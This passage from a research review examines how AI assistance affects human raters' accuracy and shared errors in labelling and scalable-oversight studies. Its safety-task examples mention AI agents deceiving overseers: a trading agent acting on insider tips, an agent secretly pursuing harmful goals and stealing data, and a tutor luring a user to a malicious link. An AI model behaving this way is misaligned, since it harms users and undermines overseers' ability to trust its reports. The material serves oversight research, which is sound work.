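The AI was better overall, but the majority vote of unassisted people was better on sentences where the AI's confidence was low. Jain and colleagues measured confidence as the share of the AI's usable runs that gave the most common verdict. On the 280 sentences where this share was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time.

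Using the human labels for those 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3%, 1.6 points better than the AI alone. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which could exaggerate it, though probably not by much. An AI with well-calibrated confidence should be right a little more than half the time when its runs split this evenly, and this one was.

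The method needs a confidence score that shows where people will do better than the AI, which may be hard to find for other tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried the method with GPT-5-mini on questions from eight datasets. Accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The AI was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of the items, and the AI's confidence did little to identify those items.

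### What the raters saw

Jain and colleagues then asked whether the AI could help people with the sentences on which it was weakest. They recruited ten separate groups of raters. One group worked without help, another saw the AI's search results, and another saw both the search results and the quotes the AI had selected as evidence.

Two groups saw the AI's verdict without any evidence, and one of them also saw the AI's confidence. Four groups saw the evidence and the AI's reasoning, and some of these also saw the verdict, the confidence or both. The last group saw two full answers side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Every assisted group read warnings that the AI could be wrong.

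The table covers the 280 low-confidence sentences. Its scores are based on individual labels rather than majority votes, so the unassisted score is 67.3% instead of the 71.3% given above.

| What raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

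The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row. The study's regression gives a similar value and shows that these raters did significantly worse than unassisted ones when the verdict was wrong. Also showing raters the AI's confidence changed little. They reached 84% when the verdict was right and again fell well below the unassisted level when it was wrong.

Based on these figures, raters who saw the reasoning and verdict adopted roughly half of the right verdicts they would otherwise have missed, and roughly a quarter of the wrong ones they would otherwise have rejected. They were selective, but the AI was wrong on almost 40% of these sentences, and the wrong verdicts they adopted cancelled most of the gain from the right ones.

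Showing raters evidence without a verdict was the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. The selected quotes seem to have mattered more than the searching, since raters who saw only search results scored 68.7%. *Human-AI Complementarity* doesn't explain why the quotes did no harm when the AI's verdict was wrong, but it raises the possibility that the AI had often found good sources and drawn the wrong conclusion from them, while raters who saw only the sources could still draw the right one.

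Written explanations may also discourage people from looking at the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), non-experts saw an AI's verdict on a claim, its certainty and an explanation, and could click to see the evidence. They used the evidence less when the explanation was in ordinary language, but went back to it when the explanation seemed weak, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which includes the study as a chapter.

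The two opposed answers did not significantly help or mislead raters, whose overall accuracy was 64.9%. Jain and colleagues suspect that many raters ignored the answers because this condition had twice as much text as any other. They also hadn't trained the AI to argue both sides, so this was a weak test of debate as a method of oversight.

### How strong is the case for evidence?

Fact-checkers shown the evidence did better than those given no help (p = 0.023), but this is modest support because nine kinds of help were each compared with the same unassisted group. They also did significantly better than those shown the opposed answers and those shown the verdict with confidence, but not significantly better than those shown the reasoning with verdict (73.3% against 69.8%).

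The claim that evidence does no harm is also uncertain. Judging by the standard errors for the other groups, the 2.5-point difference on sentences the AI got wrong has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Evidence could therefore have lowered accuracy on those sentences by 5 or 6 points without the study detecting it, though that is still much less than the drop of about 16 points among raters who saw the reasoning and verdict.

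The evidence isn't neutral either, because the AI selected the quotes while reaching its verdict, and the researchers showed raters a run that had ended in the most common verdict. One-sided quotes could lead every rater to the same wrong label even with the verdict hidden. Raters who see the same quotes still have to reach their own conclusions, but they are less independent than blind raters.

The ranking also applies to sentences the AI was unsure about. When the AI was more confident, some of the other kinds of help worked better than evidence, presumably because the AI's verdict was nearly always right. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a similar case in court work, where the AI outperformed unassisted reviewers on every legal requirement they checked. Reviewers who saw its recommendations gained more from the correct ones than they lost from the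 incorrect ones.

### Why voting corrects some errors and not others

Projects often collect several labels per item and take the majority, because raters' separate mistakes tend to cancel out. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), this works only if raters are right more often than chance and their errors are not highly correlated. Both conditions can fail if every rater sees the same wrong verdict from the AI.

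Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence condition with more raters to measure the gain from voting. Single labels on the 280 sentences were right 75.1% of the time (by coincidence, the same figure as for unassisted raters on the full set). The majority vote of about six raters was right 84.5% of the time.

Voting among six raters of that accuracy would have reached about 90% if their errors had been fully independent, and would have stayed at 75.1% if they had all made the same mistakes. The actual result lies between the two, so raters who saw only evidence still made many separate mistakes that voting could correct. They also shared some mistakes, as blind raters do when a sentence is hard for everyone.

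The study reports no measure of agreement between raters, so the next table uses the accuracy figures to infer how each kind of help affected agreement. This assumes that sentences with a right verdict are all equally hard, that those with a wrong verdict are also equally hard as one another, and that raters decide independently.

| Estimated for the 280 sentences | No help | Evidence | Evidence, reasoning and verdict |
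|---|---|---|---|
| A single label is right | 67% | 73% | 70% |
| Two raters agree | 57% | 62% | 66% |
| Both raters are wrong | 11% | 8% | 13% |
| The majority of three is right | 75% | 82% | 74% |
| Three raters are unanimous | 35% | 43% | 49% |
| A unanimous label is right | 89% | 94% | 86% |

Real sentences vary more in difficulty, so actual agreement would be higher in every column, but the comparison between columns matters more here. Raters who saw the verdict would agree most and be unanimous most often. Their unanimous labels would also be the least reliable, so a project that used agreement to choose between these interfaces would choose the wrong one.

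Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, explain why votes alone can't show whether a unanimous panel is right or wrong. Shared errors can make unanimously wrong panels more common.

Adding raters would not help, for the same reason that a large group in Karge and colleagues' voting model ends up following a mistaken leader. If the 45% applied to each sentence with a wrong verdict, a very large crowd would be 60.5% accurate, the same as the AI.

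### Voting gains when raters see the AI's answer

A third wave of the study allows a more direct check because it reports both single-label and majority accuracy, with three or four ratings per sentence. Majority voting added about 4 points of accuracy both for unassisted raters and for those who saw evidence, but it added nothing for raters who saw the evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence. Shared errors would produce this pattern, though the gain from voting measures agreement only indirectly.

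Xu, Dahmani and colleagues got similar results with a different kind of help. On 122 questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence, they showed some raters the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

| Accuracy on 122 questions | Single raters | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 28.4% | 35.2% |
| AI's two most likely answers | 38.3% | 38.5% |

Voting therefore reduced the advantage of assistance from about 10 points to about 3. Showing raters two answers did not prevent anchoring either, since they tended to settle on the first and discount the second even when the second was right. The questions were few and varied widely, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

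AI help can also make errors less alike. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, ran two experiments in which 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. In the second, novices who had AI help with earlier diagnoses were more accurate on later ones they made alone and shared fewer errors on them.

People who have just had the same training may share many mistakes. Accurate help could correct these, and the mistakes that remain may differ from person to person. But this result is for diagnoses made after the help had ended, not with the AI's prediction on screen. The AI also gave a probability of cancer, which leaves more to the reader's judgement than a verdict does. He and colleagues found more common errors among novices who had AI help during training than among those who had it during the task, so the timing of help matters as well as its content.

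### What changed as raters gained practice

The third wave also tested how long the benefit of evidence lasted. By then the raters had improved at the task, and unassisted raters were right 74.1% of the time on the low-confidence sentences, slightly more than the 73.3% that less practised raters had reached with evidence.

Seeing evidence no longer improved these raters' accuracy. Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict made no significant difference either. Raters who also saw the AI's confidence were right 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than those who worked alone.

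The worked model shows how an AI's verdicts can go from helping raters to hindering them without the AI getting any worse. In the model, raters adopt 30% of the AI's verdicts whether or not they are right. If the raters are 74.1% accurate alone and the AI is 60.5% accurate, the raters' accuracy falls to 70.0%, which matches the observed result. The same habit would lower the accuracy of a rater who is 67.3% accurate alone by only 2 points, and would help anyone less accurate than the AI.

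Practice may also have contributed to one of the study's main results, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. When majority votes from raters shown evidence replaced the AI's verdicts on the 280 sentences, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for the unassisted votes from the first wave. But the raters shown evidence could include anyone who had taken part before, and more of them rated each sentence. In the third wave, where the groups were more comparable, the best results were 90.7% with evidence and 90.4% without.

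In a further test, raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their labels right. The bonus raised unassisted raters' accuracy on sentences where the AI was wrong from 61% to 67%. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did far worse on those sentences than unassisted raters with the same bonus. The advantage of raters who saw evidence over unassisted raters shrank to 3.5 points and was not statistically significant.

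So help that works for new raters may be useless to them a few weeks later. Projects with a stable team would have to keep comparing assisted labels with blind ones, because a single test at the start would go out of date.

### What counts as over-reliance

Jain and colleagues counted over-reliance only when assisted raters did significantly worse than unassisted raters on sentences where the AI was wrong. This is consistent with how this report has used the term so far. In *Show me the evidence*, by contrast, raters decided whether to rely on the AI's verdict, so accepting a wrong verdict counts as over-reliance even if the rater would have made the same mistake without the AI.

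Whether raters over-relied on an AI can depend on how over-reliance is defined. In Xu, Dahmani and colleagues' study, assisted raters scored 5.3 points higher than unassisted ones where GPT-5-mini was wrong, a difference that was not significant. By DeepMind's standard, they did not over-rely on the AI. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues still describe over-reliance, because assistance raised scores by 17.4 points where the AI was right.

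Defining over-reliance by statistical significance can also treat similar drops in accuracy differently. Jain and colleagues conclude that raters over-relied on the verdict when it came with confidence or reasoning, but not when it appeared alone. Yet the largest drop among the groups they found not to over-rely was almost identical to the drop in the group that saw the verdict with confidence. Either drop would take accuracy from 61.5% to about 53%, but only the one in the verdict-with-confidence group was statistically significant. The study therefore gives little reason to think that showing a verdict alone, or reasoning without a verdict, avoids over-reliance.

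Group averages can also hide harm. If evidence misled some raters and helped an equal number, accuracy would not change, and the study would show no over-reliance. The researchers also counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer, so a rater who became unsure because of a wrong verdict counts the same as one who accepted it.

The AI fact-checker is old, and a current one would probably make fewer errors. Raters would then share fewer errors, but they would also have fewer sentences on which to correct the AI. The experiment covers only one task, and raters could find the answers with a search engine. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) treats showing evidence without a verdict as a promising starting point for safety tasks, where raters often can't look up the answer.

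## Assisted raters on eight AI safety tasks

A test of scalable oversight has to show that AI-assisted raters judge correctly when the AI is wrong. Overall accuracy can't show this, because raters can raise it just by accepting the AI's answers.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people two-option questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and let them question an AI model before answering. The model's answer was right on three of each person's four questions. People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards, but someone who accepted every one of the model's answers would have scored 75%. On the questions the model got wrong, people were right in 72 of 192 cases, or 38%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Recchia and colleagues argue that oversight methods should have to do better than simply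 accepting the model's answers.

Agreement is an even weaker test, since raters who accept every suggested answer also agree perfectly. Shi, Christ and colleagues give an example in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. An AI trading agent bought shares after insider tips, then sent its manager a report that mentioned the tips. Three raters working without help all said the report was not deceptive, which matched the reference label. Three others saw an AI's argument for each answer, and all said the report was deceptive. Both groups agreed perfectly, so only the reference label shows that the second group was wrong.

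### Eight tasks and two kinds of help

That report was one of 3,957 items from eight datasets. Shi and colleagues recruited 416 people from Prolific's pool for AI evaluation work and collected 35,613 judgements, three per item in each of three conditions. They chose datasets that had reliable reference labels and on which a screening model scored below 70%, so that people would have errors to correct.

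| Dataset | Items | What the rater decides |
|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench | 1,227 | Which proposed answers to a question about a culture are true |
| Attune | 800 | Which of two chatbot replies is better |
| SafeAgent | 640 | Whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task |
| Liar's Bench | 464 | Whether an AI's last message is deceptive |
| BBEH-Safety | 300 | The answer to a reasoning puzzle |
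| FACTS | 300 | The answer to a factual question that needs a web search |
| Diff-Aware | 120 | Questions about group differences in law and medicine |
| SHADE-Arena | 106 | Whether an AI agent is secretly pursuing a harmful goal |

In one assisted condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short reason. The researchers put the candidates in random order and hid the model's confidence to discourage raters from simply accepting its top answer.

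In the other, Gemini 3 Flash split each task into subtasks. It filled in the answers it was confident about, which raters could edit, and left the rest for them. It then divided the unresolved parts further or assembled a final answer for the rater to review. Raters often had little left to do. On CulturalBench, the model filled in 96% of the subtasks and left no blanks in 86.5% of sessions.

### Fewer corrections where they mattered

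The table shows how often the three raters' most common answer was right. For items the model got right, the study reports the changes (7.3 and 11.5 points), and the levels in those two rows are calculated from its other figures.

| | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| **Three candidate answers from Sonnet** | | |
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Items Sonnet got right | 76% | 84% |
| Items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
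| **Subtasks from Gemini** | | |
| All items | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Items Gemini got right | 78% | 89% |
| Items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but raters corrected far fewer of the model's errors, a loss that neither accuracy nor agreement would have shown. Raters who accepted all of Sonnet's answers would have scored 65.3%, higher than any group in the table, without correcting any errors.

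The effect of help varied by task. Candidate answers and subtasks each raised accuracy on Diff-Aware by more than 30 points. Candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on FACTS, where the assisting model could not search the web. On SafeAgent, raters correctly judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with candidate answers, and 84.9% with subtasks.

Showing the candidates in random order did not stop raters from following the model. When Sonnet's top choice was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who chose one of the candidates picked the right one only 11% of the time on Liar's Bench and 16% on Attune. Raters couldn't see which candidate was Sonnet's top choice, so its written reasons probably revealed the choice or persuaded them.

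Pre-filled subtask answers could also pass the model's preference on to raters. For one pair of chatbot replies, Gemini marked reply B as more empathetic and then as better overall. All three assisted raters chose B, while all three unassisted raters correctly chose A. But assistance can also mislead raters without making them agree. On a question about a Danish film director, three raters relied on different pre-filled facts and gave three different wrong names.

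### Measuring mistakes that people share with the model

Shi and colleagues count useful human corrections with a measure they call opportunity. Let $H$ be 1 if the human label is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $A$ be the same for the AI's answer. Opportunity is the share of items on which people are right and the AI is wrong:

$$\Omega = \Pr(H=1, A=0)$$

$\Omega$ was 12.7% of items for unassisted raters and Sonnet, and fell to about 7% when raters saw candidate answers. No method of choosing between the human label and the AI's answer can gain more than $\Omega$ over the AI alone.

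Their second measure, excess joint error, shows whether people and the AI fail on the same items more often than their separate error rates would predict:

$$C_{\text{err}} = \Pr(H=0, A=0) - \Pr(H=0)\Pr(A=0)$$

The covariance between the two error indicators is zero if the errors are unrelated. Dividing it by the product of the indicators' standard deviations gives an ordinary correlation. The values below are calculated from the study's published accuracies.

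| | Both wrong | Expected if unrelated | Excess joint error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet and unassisted raters | 22.0% | 13.0% | 0.090 | 0.39 |
| Sonnet and raters with its candidates | 27.6% | 13.3% | 0.143 | 0.62 |
| Gemini and unassisted raters | 23.4% | 13.7% | 0.097 | 0.42 |
| Gemini and raters with its subtasks | 28.6% | 13.0% | 0.156 | 0.68 |

On held-out items, Shi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of unassisted people and those of the models, and 0.60 between Sonnet's errors and Gemini's. The lower correlation is a reason to consult people even when they are less accurate than a second model. On seven of the eight datasets, unassisted people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did. For example, they refused 48 unsafe household tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that they accepted. Once people had the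 model's help, their errors resembled the model's about as closely as another model's would.

Raters who repeat the model's mistakes end up making the same mistakes as each other, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. Agreement was a poor indicator of accuracy in this study anyway. The level of agreement within a group of three scored only 0.64 at distinguishing right labels from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

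A developer might limit the damage by using the human answer only when the rater is more confident than the AI. When the study tested this rule, most of the benefit of assistance disappeared, because the system already used the AI's answer on 60% to 70% of items. Much of the harm from candidate answers remained. On items Sonnet got wrong, the combined system was 7.2 points less accurate when raters saw candidate answers than when they had no assistance. When raters saw subtasks instead, the loss was 1.7 points, which could be chance.

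### How secure the result is

Shi and colleagues warn that their comparisons are observational. They collected the labels for each condition in a separate study, used different people for each condition on any given dataset, and have no record of random assignment. Some groups were also small, with only 11 people labelling SafeAgent without help.

Differences between the groups could distort the size of the effect, but they are unlikely to explain its pattern. A less able group should do worse on every kind of item, whereas the assisted groups did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong. The simplest explanation is that the assistance made people more likely to choose the model's answers.

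Wrong reference labels are a further concern because they make a correct model look mistaken. In one SHADE-Arena transcript, assisted raters appeared to have followed the model's wrong verdict of "suspicious", but the AI agent had in fact stolen data, as the model described. The Attune labels record the original user's preference, which may have depended on an earlier conversation that raters didn't see. The study required at least 90% of a dataset's labels to be correct. If 10% were wrong and people found those items no harder than others the model got right, the wrong labels would explain less than half of the fall from 36.7% to 20.6%.

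Two errors in handling the data could have been more serious, but the researchers found and corrected both. In an early version of the analysis, unassisted groups on FACTS had about seven raters per item and assisted groups about three, which made the unassisted majority look better than it should have. On CulturalBench, a strict formatting rule discarded 25.8% of unassisted answers but almost no subtask answers, which made subtasks look better.

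Other kinds of help have done better on other tasks. In the court study, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, assisted reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested people identifying which law a piece of online content broke. Some got "evaluative" help, which is meant to help people weigh the options instead of recommending one. When the AI was wrong, they were right 28 percentage points more often than people given conventional explanations. That comparison doesn't show whether they did better than people with no help. Shi and colleagues suggest showing evidence without verdicts and asking for a person's own judgement before showing any advice.

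### The study that introduced the two methods

Shi and colleagues adapted both kinds of help from Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, whose test of showing two answers is described in the previous section. The earlier study also tried subtasks on the same 122 questions. The table gives the accuracy of single raters.

| | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
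| Two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing two answers produced gains both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, but only the 17.4-point gain when it was right was significant. When the AI was wrong, raters still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. They were right in 22.0% of those cases, compared with 28.9% when they rejected the suggestions.

Subtasks made no significant difference on either group of questions. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues take this as a sign of less over-reliance, arguing that people answered subtasks without seeing the model's answers. But they also write that the interface displayed the AI's proposed answers. The AI also answered about 80% of the subtasks itself, and GPT-5-mini assembled the final answer from all the parts.

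The missing asymmetry seems to come from a fault in how the AI split up one type of task. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the conversation into ten subtasks about gardening, none of which covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. The subtask method got all 17 deception questions wrong, including 14 that the AI had answered correctly when asked directly.

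The published results for each dataset allow these questions to be excluded. On the remaining 105, subtasks raised accuracy from about 38% to 52% where the AI was right, but only from 19% to 21% where it was wrong. With two answers, accuracy was 59% where the AI was right and 22% where it was wrong. With the broken cases removed, both methods therefore helped more where the AI was right, though the numbers are small.

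This brings the two studies' findings closer together, since in both, help mainly moved people towards answers the AI had got right. They differ on whether help also led people to correct fewer of the AI's errors, probably because unassisted people corrected fewer in the earlier study, leaving less room for a drop. The earlier study used questions on which the AI was unsure, and these were usually hard for people too. Its single raters were right on only 19.3% of the questions the AI got wrong, while the majority labels in the later study were right on more than a third. The later study also included items on which the AI was confidently wrong, where its reasons may have been more convincing.

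### Debates and critiques without reference labels

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on little-known scientific and technological topics and recorded what each judge believed beforehand. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate. Among people who questioned a single AI adviser, assigned to argue for either the true or the false answer, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, yet their confidence increased. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar contrast for claims about COVID-19, where accuracy rose by 6.9 points with debate and fell by 1.3 points with a single adviser.

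These results are encouraging because a judge could not succeed by always trusting the AI, but the evidence from Carro and colleagues is modest. Their debate judges began below 50%, so answering at random afterwards would have produced about half the gain. The percentages imply roughly 90 judges for debate and 80 for the single adviser, too few to be confident that the final scores of 57.6% and 48.8% differ.

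Without reference labels, the researchers would have known only how many judges changed their minds, how confident they were and how often they agreed. The single-adviser results show that confidence can rise when accuracy does not. Agreement can too, because judges who read the same transcript can all be persuaded by the same false argument. Carro and colleagues also had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss debates until all three agreed. The discussion lowered the panels' accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

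Without known flaws, agreement among raters who share a critique also doesn't show whether the critique was right. McAleese and colleagues could measure what CriticGPT caught because contractors had planted bugs in the code. The problem matters more when the judgements become training data. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for example, tests debate as a way of producing reward labels.

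Researchers can validate an oversight method only on tasks where they can establish the answers. In one approach, called sandwiching, non-experts work with AI help and experts check the results. The test needs enough items on which the AI is wrong, and researchers have to report accuracy on those items separately, as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also recommends. Assisted people should do better on those items than unassisted people, without losing so much accuracy on the other items that deferring to the AI would be better overall.

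Passing such a test doesn't guarantee that the method will work on harder tasks. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a model did better than either the model or people working alone. On factual questions, those who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. People may have done well by answering the questions they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest, a strategy that stops helping once the model knows everything they do.

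## Study designs that separate consensus from shared anchoring

When assisted raters agree, collecting more assisted labels can't show whether they judged the items the same way or were only influenced by the same suggestions. To find out, researchers have to vary what raters see. Study designs that do this differ in what they can establish, and some need a hundred times as many labels as others to detect the same effect.

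### How statistical offices checked their coders

Statistical offices faced this problem long before language models. In a census, coders turn written answers about people's work into code numbers for occupation and industry, and someone else checks the codes. *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (Lyberg, 1986) describes two ways to do this. In dependent verification, the checker sees the first coder's number and decides whether to change it. In independent verification, other coders work from the same answer without seeing that number, and the office usually takes the majority code.

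A test of dependent verification in Sweden's 1965 census had three skilled coders independently recode a sample and treated their majority code as correct. The census checkers had reduced errors from 19 to 9 on an easy question, a person's relationship to the head of the household, but only from 80 to 53 on industry, which had a three-digit code. Statistics Sweden's rule of thumb was that checkers leave half of all errors unchanged. Harris, in *An Overview of the Quality Control Program*, reports that in some American studies checkers accepted up to 70% of wrong codes but almost never changed a right one. In *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012), control coders still missed at least half of the errors.

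Some of these misses aren't due to anchoring, because the checkers would have made the same mistakes on their own. Dependent verification can also be useful, and Lyberg points out that the better coder should go first if checkers catch half of the errors regardless of who made them. Checking would then reduce a 20% error rate to 10%, and a 10% error rate to 5%. By the same reasoning, a model that is more accurate than the raters should label first, provided its errors are no harder to spot than theirs.

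Independent verification costs more, but the US National Center for Health Statistics found a cheaper way to do it. From 1982, two coders independently coded a sample of medical records, and a third was needed only when they disagreed. An earlier study of death records had suggested that the first two would disagree in about 7% of cases. In that study, a code was right 98.5% of the time when three independent coders all chose it, and slightly less than 80% of the time when only two of the three did. Agreement in that study was strong evidence of accuracy because the coders had not seen each other's work. Independent coders can still make the same mistake. Lyberg repeats an example in which two coders overlook an extra instruction and outvote the one who followed it.

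### A blind group chosen at random

The most direct test for a labelling project is to randomly assign raters to label the same items with or without suggestions. Any difference in agreement beyond chance is then an effect of the suggestions. The studies of housing comments and school plans, where every rater worked blind first, had no such comparison.

A blind group also reveals the adoption rate $a$. If blind raters choose the model's label on a share $m_0$ of items, and assisted raters choose it on a share $m_1$, then

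$$a = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{1 - m_0}$$

Most of the estimates in earlier sections use this calculation. It doesn't show whether the suggestions improved the labels, because that requires reference labels, and its results apply only to raters like those who took part.

Blind labelling is slower, though not prohibitively so. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, it took 50% longer than labelling with suggestions. At that rate, having raters label a random tenth of the items blind instead of with suggestions would add 5% to the total time. Collecting blind labels for a tenth of the items in addition to the assisted ones would add 15%.

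### Comparing three kinds of pairs

With both groups in place, researchers can also measure agreement between blind and assisted raters. Schulz and colleagues compared these mixed pairs with blind pairs, a test that misses anchoring on items where blind raters are evenly split. Including the assisted pairs fixes this. Write $A$ for the observed agreement in each kind of pair:

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A_{\text{assisted}} + A_{\text{blind}}\right) - A_{\text{mixed}}$$

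For yes/no labels, $D$ is the average of $(q_i - p_i)^2$, where $p_i$ is the chance that a blind rater says yes to item $i$ and $q_i$ is the chance that an assisted rater does. $D$ is zero only if the suggestions left the chance of a yes unchanged on every item. If blind raters split evenly on every item and assisted raters always follow the suggestion, Schulz and colleagues' test detects nothing, but $D$ is 0.25.

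Applied to the alphas from their first three batches with suggestions, the formula gives about 0.04 in teaching and 0.02 in medicine, up from slightly below zero in both fields before any suggestions. So few batches are weak evidence, but they point to a shift that the mixed pairs alone did not reveal. The measure needs at least two blind and two assisted raters per item, and it doesn't show whether a shift is harmful or helpful.

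### Recording a label before the suggestion appears

In some studies, raters label each item on their own before seeing the model's suggestion. This provides a blind label for every item, which is the right basis for an agreement score, and shows who changed their mind. But it saves no labelling time, because raters have already done the whole task before they get any help.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. The AI improved their performance overall, but wrong advice also overturned correct estimates, at a rate the researchers put at about 7%.

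Studies of this kind often measure influence by the weight of advice. For a first estimate $I$, advice $A$ and a final estimate $F$, this is

$$\frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

An expert who moves from 40% to 50% after seeing an AI estimate of 60% has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. This measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and many researchers cut off values outside the range from 0 to 1, which can hide how far people moved. Rosbach and colleagues instead fitted a model that treats the final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's first estimate and the AI's. The AI's estimate had almost as much influence as the expert's first one.

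The AI may not have caused all of that apparent influence. An expert whose first estimate was too high by chance will probably give a lower one two weeks later, even without the AI's advice. If the AI is accurate, this looks like a move towards its advice. The 7% has a similar problem, since some correct estimates would have become wrong anyway. Lyberg, for example, mentions coders who gave a different code more than 10% of the time when they saw the same material again.

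Researchers can correct for this by withholding the suggestion on a random half of the items in the second round. Among items where a rater's first label differed from the model's, suppose raters switch to the model's label on a share $c_1$ when they see the suggestion and a share $c_0$ when they don't. The adoption rate is then $(c_1 - c_0)/(1 - c_0)$. If raters switch on 40% of items with the suggestion and 15% without it, the adoption rate is 0.29, lower than the 0.40 switching rate with the suggestion shown.

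Showing the suggestion right after the first label would leave less time for such drift. However, raters who have just chosen a label may defend it, so they could adopt the suggestion less often than raters in a project that shows it from the start.

### Choosing the suggestion at random

Researchers can measure adoption without a blind group or reference labels if a program decides at random whether to suggest yes or no. Because the suggestion is random, items with a suggested yes and items with a suggested no have the same average blind probability of a yes, $\bar{p}$, apart from chance. In the adoption model, the yes rates are therefore

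$$a + (1-a)\,\bar{p} \quad \text{when the suggestion is yes}$$

$$(1-a)\,\bar{p} \quad \text{when the suggestion is no}$$

and the difference between them is $a$. If raters say yes to 70% of the items with a suggested yes and 30% of those with a suggested no, the adoption rate is 0.4. If adoption varies from item to item, the difference gives its average.

If the task has clear yes/no answers, half of these suggestions will be wrong. Raters may soon stop trusting them, and the estimate would then describe how people treat a useless assistant. A better version keeps a real model's suggestions and reverses a small random share of them. Researchers compare how often raters give the model's original label when they saw it and when they saw the opposite. The difference is again $a$, and most of the suggestions raters see are genuine. The reversed items need new labels afterwards.

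### Suggestions from two models

Researchers can get contrasting suggestions from two models without reversing any labels. On items where the models differ, randomly assigning each rater to one model makes the suggestion that rater sees a random yes or no, so the estimator above applies.

A second estimator uses agreement. Some pairs of raters share a source, meaning that both see the same model's suggestions, while in other pairs each rater sees a different model's. On an item where the models differ, write $q_1$ for the chance that a rater says yes after a suggested yes, and $q_0$ for the chance after a suggested no. The difference $q_1 - q_0$ is $a$. A pair with different sources matches with probability

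$$q_1 q_0 + (1-q_1)(1-q_0)$$

A pair that shares a source matches with probability $q_1^2 + (1-q_1)^2$ or $q_0^2 + (1-q_0)^2$, depending on the model. With equal numbers of pairs for each model, the average of these two exceeds the probability for different sources by $(q_1 - q_0)^2$, or $a^2$. On items where the models agree, the source makes no difference. If the models differ on a share $d$ of all items, then

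$$A_{\text{same}} - A_{\text{different}} = a^2 d$$

If raters adopt half of the suggested labels and the models differ on 20% of items, the gap is 5 percentage points across all items and 25 points on the items where the models differ.

The table shows how much data each comparison needs per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level. It uses the worked example in which raters and models are each right 75% of the time on balanced items.

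| What researchers compare | Adoption rate 0.5 | Adoption rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes labels after a random yes or no | 12 labels | 95 labels |
| Matches with the model, blind or assisted | 90 labels | 620 labels |
| Agreement, blind or assisted pairs | 390 pairs | 16,000 pairs |
| Agreement, same or different model, all items | 1,300 pairs | 57,000 pairs |
| Agreement, same or different model, differing items only | 60 pairs | 2,400 pairs |

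Agreement is an inefficient way to detect light adoption because it changes with $a^2$. If a study with a few hundred pairs finds no change in agreement, that is therefore only weak evidence against light adoption.

Unlike the adoption rate, the agreement gap can show whether raters adopt suggestions mostly on certain items. If they do, the gap on differing items equals the average of $a^2$, which is larger than the square of the average $a$. With an adoption rate of 0.5, a gap of 36 points instead of 25 would mean that adoption is concentrated, probably on the items where raters are least sure.

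Restricting the study to items that the two models label differently is easy, since the models can label everything in advance and 300 items would supply about 60. But those items are probably harder than average, so raters may adopt suggestions on them more often than on other items. The design also misses any errors that the two models share, as the comparison of parsers showed.

These numbers assume that every label or pair is independent. If a few people supply all the labels, researchers need more labels, and ideally more people. *Bias in the Loop* allowed for this by planning its sample with a design effect of 1.25, which means about a quarter more participants.

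### Planting errors on purpose

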